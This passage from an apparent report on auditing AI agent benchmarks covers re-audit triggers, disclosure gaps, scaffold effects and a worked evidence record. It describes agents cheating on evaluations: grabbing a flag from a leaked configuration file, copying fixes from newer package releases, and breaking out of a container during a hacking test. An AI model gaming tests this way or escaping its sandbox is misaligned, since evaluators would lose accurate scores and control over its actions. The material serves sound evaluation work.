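The remaining factor of 50 can't be divided precisely among the models, tools, prompts and definitions, because they all changed together. Having one reviewer apply one definition to both sets of transcripts would show how much of the difference comes from the counting. Running CAISI's older models in the newer setup would then separate the effect of the models from that of the tools and prompts.

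### When to audit again

An audit describes one version of a benchmark, so any edit is a reason to repeat part of the audit. When the edit affects only one task's instruction or tests, a narrower check seems enough, though Wang, Li and colleagues want a full pass through the checklist. After a change to shared code, maintainers should rerun every task's reference solution, an empty submission and all saved exploits, since the change could break any task or reopen an old flaw.

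Changes outside a benchmark can break its tasks even when nobody edits them, as happened with 12 of the repaired Terminal-Bench tasks. Maintainers can catch most such failures by running the reference solutions on a schedule. Delaying repairs can waste many tokens. Buchanan and colleagues estimate that, on the repaired tasks, 28.8% of the tokens in failed attempts on version 2.0 went into work that version 2.1 shows to be solvable. Running the reference solutions won't reveal newly leaked answers, so maintainers also need to search the web for published solutions from time to time.

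A new model requires new attacks even if the benchmark hasn't changed. NIST warns that more capable models may find new ways to cheat, and Zhong and colleagues recommend updating the attacker periodically. The best attacker is often the model about to be measured, since it has the same blind spots in both roles. If that model refuses to attack or solves the tasks honestly, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did, the auditor should add another model of similar ability.

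Giving an agent new tools can also turn a harmless weakness into a leak. A solution on a public website, for example, matters only if the agent can search the web. Moving a benchmark to different infrastructure can create leaks too. CAISI found that its agents had obtained a Cybench flag from a configuration file that someone had accidentally left within their reach. An audit of the public benchmark could easily have missed that file, so evaluators need to check the copy they run.

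## What evidence should accompany a score?

An audit helps readers of a score only if the score comes with the audit's findings and the settings used to produce it, but most scores come with neither.

### What people disclose now

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) starts from two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model differed by about ten points. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold's version labels had since changed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite after an afternoon of reading.

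They then examined the papers that introduced 12 well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older static tests. A single rater gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields, depending on how much the paper and its code repository disclosed.

| Field | What full disclosure includes | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, choice of tasks, grader version | 0.56 | 1.00 |
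| Harness specification | Scaffold, tools, stopping rule, exact container | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Number of failures of each kind, by task | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean score | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reported the cost of its runs or identified its container image exactly. Some gave a tag, a name that a maintainer can later attach to a different image. A digest is safer because software computes it from the image's contents, so any change to them produces a new digest.

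The lower agent mean comes from the identity, cost and failure fields. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field, which applies only to agents, pulls the mean down, but without that field it would be slightly lower, at 0.36.

A second rater might well have given different scores. MBPP, a static programming test, got full marks on cost for reporting the computing used in training, but the SWE-bench paper got none for reporting the same thing. Giving MBPP a zero on cost as well would lower the mean for static benchmarks to 0.59. The sample is also small and covers papers that introduced benchmarks, not the results others later reported on them.

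Those later results are no better documented. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on the model's output. The true share could be lower, because the collecting software may have missed details that evaluators published elsewhere. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' results included none of these basic settings, while the outsiders' results included 16.6% of them.

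Missing settings matter most when two sources disagree. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the tables that companies published when they launched new models. On AutomationBench, Anthropic's table gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 19.6%, while Meta's gave them 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 leads in both tables, but anyone who took Opus 5's score from Anthropic and Sol's from Meta would put Sol about 20 points ahead. This mistake is easy to make because the companies themselves mix their own runs with scores from leaderboards and competitors' announcements.

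### Proposals for fuller reporting

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard have an audit trail. The trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, what the maintainers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also show a score for that part.

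The rule is mainly for people who buy or deploy models. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reorganises a team around a model's 70% score on SWE-bench Verified, unaware that OpenAI no longer trusts the benchmark. An audit alone wouldn't fully solve this problem. OpenAI reported how many tasks were broken in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, but Ganhotra points out that it didn't publish a verdict for each task, so other people couldn't recalculate their scores without the broken tasks.

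Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a benchmark called Expert-SWE, but didn't describe the tasks, explain how it had vetted them or give scores for other companies' models.

In January 2026, CAISI, a government evaluator, introduced a voluntary draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argued that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on a task may fail on any given attempt. It also recommended reporting the worst outcomes, since an average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as equal failures.

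In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, issued advice for third-party evaluators that complements the NIST draft. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, its provider, the exact code version and all relevant settings. It also tells them to tune their prompts on different tasks from those they use for the final score. The document formally excludes agent evaluations, although it says many of its practices apply to them. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow it closely and still leave readers unsure what a score means.

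How to interpret a score depends partly on whether the tasks measure the ability named in the claim. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured it, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper recommends defining the ability precisely, stating what the benchmark leaves out and choosing representative tasks. It also recommends separate tests for unrelated skills, such as following a strict output format. By this standard, a score on 200 Python bug fixes can support a claim about fixing bugs in Python, but is weak evidence about software engineering in general.

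### How much the settings matter

The choice of scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested several models with different scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one Claude Opus model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but at the harder level the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds.

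The effect varies widely between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree when ranking the same models. The agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks. For anyone planning to use a different scaffold, a ranking from one scaffold is therefore fairly informative on CORE-Bench Hard but nearly useless on Online Mind2Web.

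An agent's score can change substantially between identical runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks from 66.7% to 40.0%, a difference of four tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two tasks, on a rerun with nothing changed. With only one run of each configuration, a reader couldn't tell how much of GPT-4o's drop came from the scaffold.

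Compute limits also affect results. AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising them changed the abilities it measured, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and how quickly leading models seemed to improve. An evaluator should therefore publish the limits and say how many runs reached them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" for the scaffold, also calls for disclosing the tools, the rules on file and network access, how the scaffold manages memory, and when the agent retries or stops.

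### A worked evidence record

The following record is for an invented benchmark of 200 Python bug-fixing tasks. Model M attempts each task five times and passes 700 of its 1,000 attempts.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Benchmark 2.1, with the commit of the grading code, a digest for each container, the scaffold and model versions, and the run dates |
| Access rules | No network access except a package registry. The prompt lets agents install packages but forbids them to look up fixes |
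| Resources | Two hours and $10 per attempt. 14 attempts reached a limit |
| Consistency | Model M passed 170 tasks at least once and 110 in all five attempts |
| Audit of the tasks | An engineer read the shared grading code. A language model inspected all 200 tasks and flagged 30. People checked those and a random 40 of the other 170 |
| Audit of the runs | A language model reviewed all 700 passing transcripts, and people checked its findings |
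| Not done | Nobody had a model as strong as Model M attack the graders |
| Confirmed false fails | 40, on 12 tasks whose tests reject correct work |
| Confirmed false passes | 30, on eight tasks whose tests accept wrong work |
| Confirmed cheating | 45 other passes, in which the agent copied the fix from a newer release of the package |

The 20 defective tasks account for 100 attempts and 52 passes. Without them, Model M has 648 passes in 900 attempts, or 72.0%. All 45 cheated passes were on the remaining 180 tasks, so the score also depends on how those passes are counted.

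| Treatment of the 45 cheated passes | All 200 tasks | 180 tasks without confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as passes | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Discarded | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Counted as fails | 65.5% | 67.0% |

The evaluator could reasonably use 67.0% as the headline score, because the prompt had forbidden looking up fixes. Readers who prefer another treatment can use one of the other five figures. CAISI suggests discarding cheated runs when they are rare, and having the grader fail them automatically when they are common.

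The 67.0% has a margin of error of about six points either way. Treating the 900 attempts as independent would shrink the margin to about three points, but this would be misleading, because an agent that passes a task once is likely to pass it again. The 180 tasks may also include undiscovered defects. People found none in the 40 unflagged tasks they checked, but there could still be up to ten among the 170.

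Most of the first half of the record can be produced automatically. Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide small additions to two existing scaffolds, and these additions write a file of versions, settings, costs and failures after each run. The second half takes most of the effort because it requires human judgement.

### Different uses of the same record

The evidence needed depends on the score's intended use. To rank two models, an evaluator should run both with the same harness version and limits, then check whether any way of handling the cheated runs changes the order. Errors that affect both models equally do little harm to a ranking, which is why repairing nearly a third of Terminal-Bench's tasks hardly changed its ranking. Knowing whether one model cheats more than the other is therefore more useful for a ranking than knowing the exact number of defective tasks.

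Ranking is also the use with the best historical record. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) introduces Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable and has studied why they have driven progress anyway. According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked test data away, but they put it online and competed on it for years. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the page about Hardt's book, concludes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did."

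The magazine's main example of success is from 2012, when a neural network easily beat other programs at classifying images on the ImageNet benchmark, which helped start the deep-learning boom. Researchers could learn from this comparison which method was better without needing ImageNet to measure vision exactly. *The emerging science of benchmarks* (Hardt, 2024) lists the external validity of model rankings, or whether they hold outside the original test, among the questions that a science of benchmarks should study. This is harder to establish for agents because they can search for the answer key, which the image classifiers of 2012 couldn't do.

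To claim that a model has an ability, an evaluator has to worry most about false passes. On the invented record, the cautious calculation subtracts the 30 false passes and the 45 cheated ones and leaves the false fails alone:

$$\frac{700 - 30 - 45}{1000} = 62.5\%$$

Someone who wants to use Model M without supervision would also care that it passed only 110 of the 200 tasks (55%) on every one of its five attempts.

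The priorities are reversed when an evaluator wants to rule out a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems. A false fail is then the graver error, because it could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. If the invented tasks tested hacking, the evaluator should keep every pass and add the 40 false fails:

$$\frac{700 + 40}{1000} = 74.0\%$$

An attacker can also try repeatedly, so the 170 tasks (85%) that the model passed at least once are more relevant than its average. Even 85% isn't an upper limit on the model's ability, since a better scaffold or more compute might raise it. Evaluators therefore have to show that they tried hard to get the model's best performance, and search the failed runs for refusals, broken tools and overly tight limits. The international network's guidance also calls for documenting whether the model's safeguards were on, and suggests worst-case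 statistics for assessing risk.

Counting cheating as failure can be a serious mistake in this setting. An agent that breaks out of its container during a hacking test has violated the rules, but it has also demonstrated the ability the test was meant to detect. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how cheating was counted.

### Publishing the tasks or protecting the answers

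Outsiders can check an evaluation more easily when its tasks, grading code and transcripts are public. Ghosh (2026) argues in the Hugging Face guide *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that keeping methods, code and data private also makes an evaluation harder for others to build on. But publishing this material also makes it available to the agents. Zeng and colleagues' attackers did far better when they could read the grading code, and a model may memorise public answers in training.

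The US government's standards agency, NIST, has started a voluntary programme that tests models on data they haven't seen and supplies common metrics and scoring (Defense One, 2026). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, keeping the data hidden is meant to make the results more rigorous than those of public benchmarks. The programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet help people who compare coding agents.

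Keeping tasks secret protects the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing a broken test. CAISI suggests that evaluators share data for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest private. Readers could then judge the quality of the shared tasks, though they would have to trust that the hidden ones are similar. An outside auditor with access to the whole set could check this and publish a verdict for each task under a code number, without revealing the task.

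### Who should audit, and who should pay

Developers are often best placed to find defects because they have the transcripts and know their own infrastructure, and some have reported flaws that had helped their own models. But they also gain from high scores, and results that Reuel and colleagues collected suggest they disclose less than outsiders do. A developer's audit is useful evidence, but someone without a stake in the score should check at least a sample of it.

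Independent evaluators can catch defects that a benchmark's own team has missed. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks, used a language model to search its transcripts and found that one of the scaffolds supplied with τ-bench leaked test data. The project dropped that scaffold's results.

Outsiders need a way to get such defects fixed. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* reported its findings, with proposed repairs, to the maintainers of three benchmarks in September 2026, but couldn't do so for a fourth, MM-ToolSandbox, because that project doesn't accept outside reports. Evaluators also need the freedom to publish. METR's summary of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, needed OpenAI's approval before publication. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that leading AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access,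 and asks how to make the results useful. Agreeing on the contents of the evidence record before testing would make it harder for a company to leave out an unwelcome part.

Computing usually makes up less of an audit's cost than human labor. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 per run, so the 1,000 runs in the invented record might cost around $1,800. A language model could inspect the 200 tasks for about $120. But checking 70 tasks by hand would take 140 hours if people spent two hours on each, as the engineers who repaired SWE-bench Pro did. A company that uses the score in a product launch can easily afford this, but a small university team may not be able to, especially if it has to repeat the audit whenever a stronger model appears.

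The companies that advertise with these scores should probably pay for most of the auditing, since they benefit from the benchmarks and their models create much of the need for new audits. They shouldn't choose the auditor, who might then go easy on them to get more work. A leaderboard could charge companies a submission fee and hire the auditor itself. Public money makes more sense for tests of dangerous abilities, because the people at risk from a false fail aren't the company's customers.

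Small teams can do some of this without waiting for funding. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that a leaderboard can require a settings file with every submission and display what is missing, without running a model or coordinating with other leaderboards. AISI's free tool, optstop, stops running tests once an estimate is precise enough. The international network does not say which practices a team with little money should put first. Reading the shared grading code is a good candidate, because one flaw there can affect every task. Listing what nobody has checked costs almost nothing, and readers need that list to judge the rest of the record.
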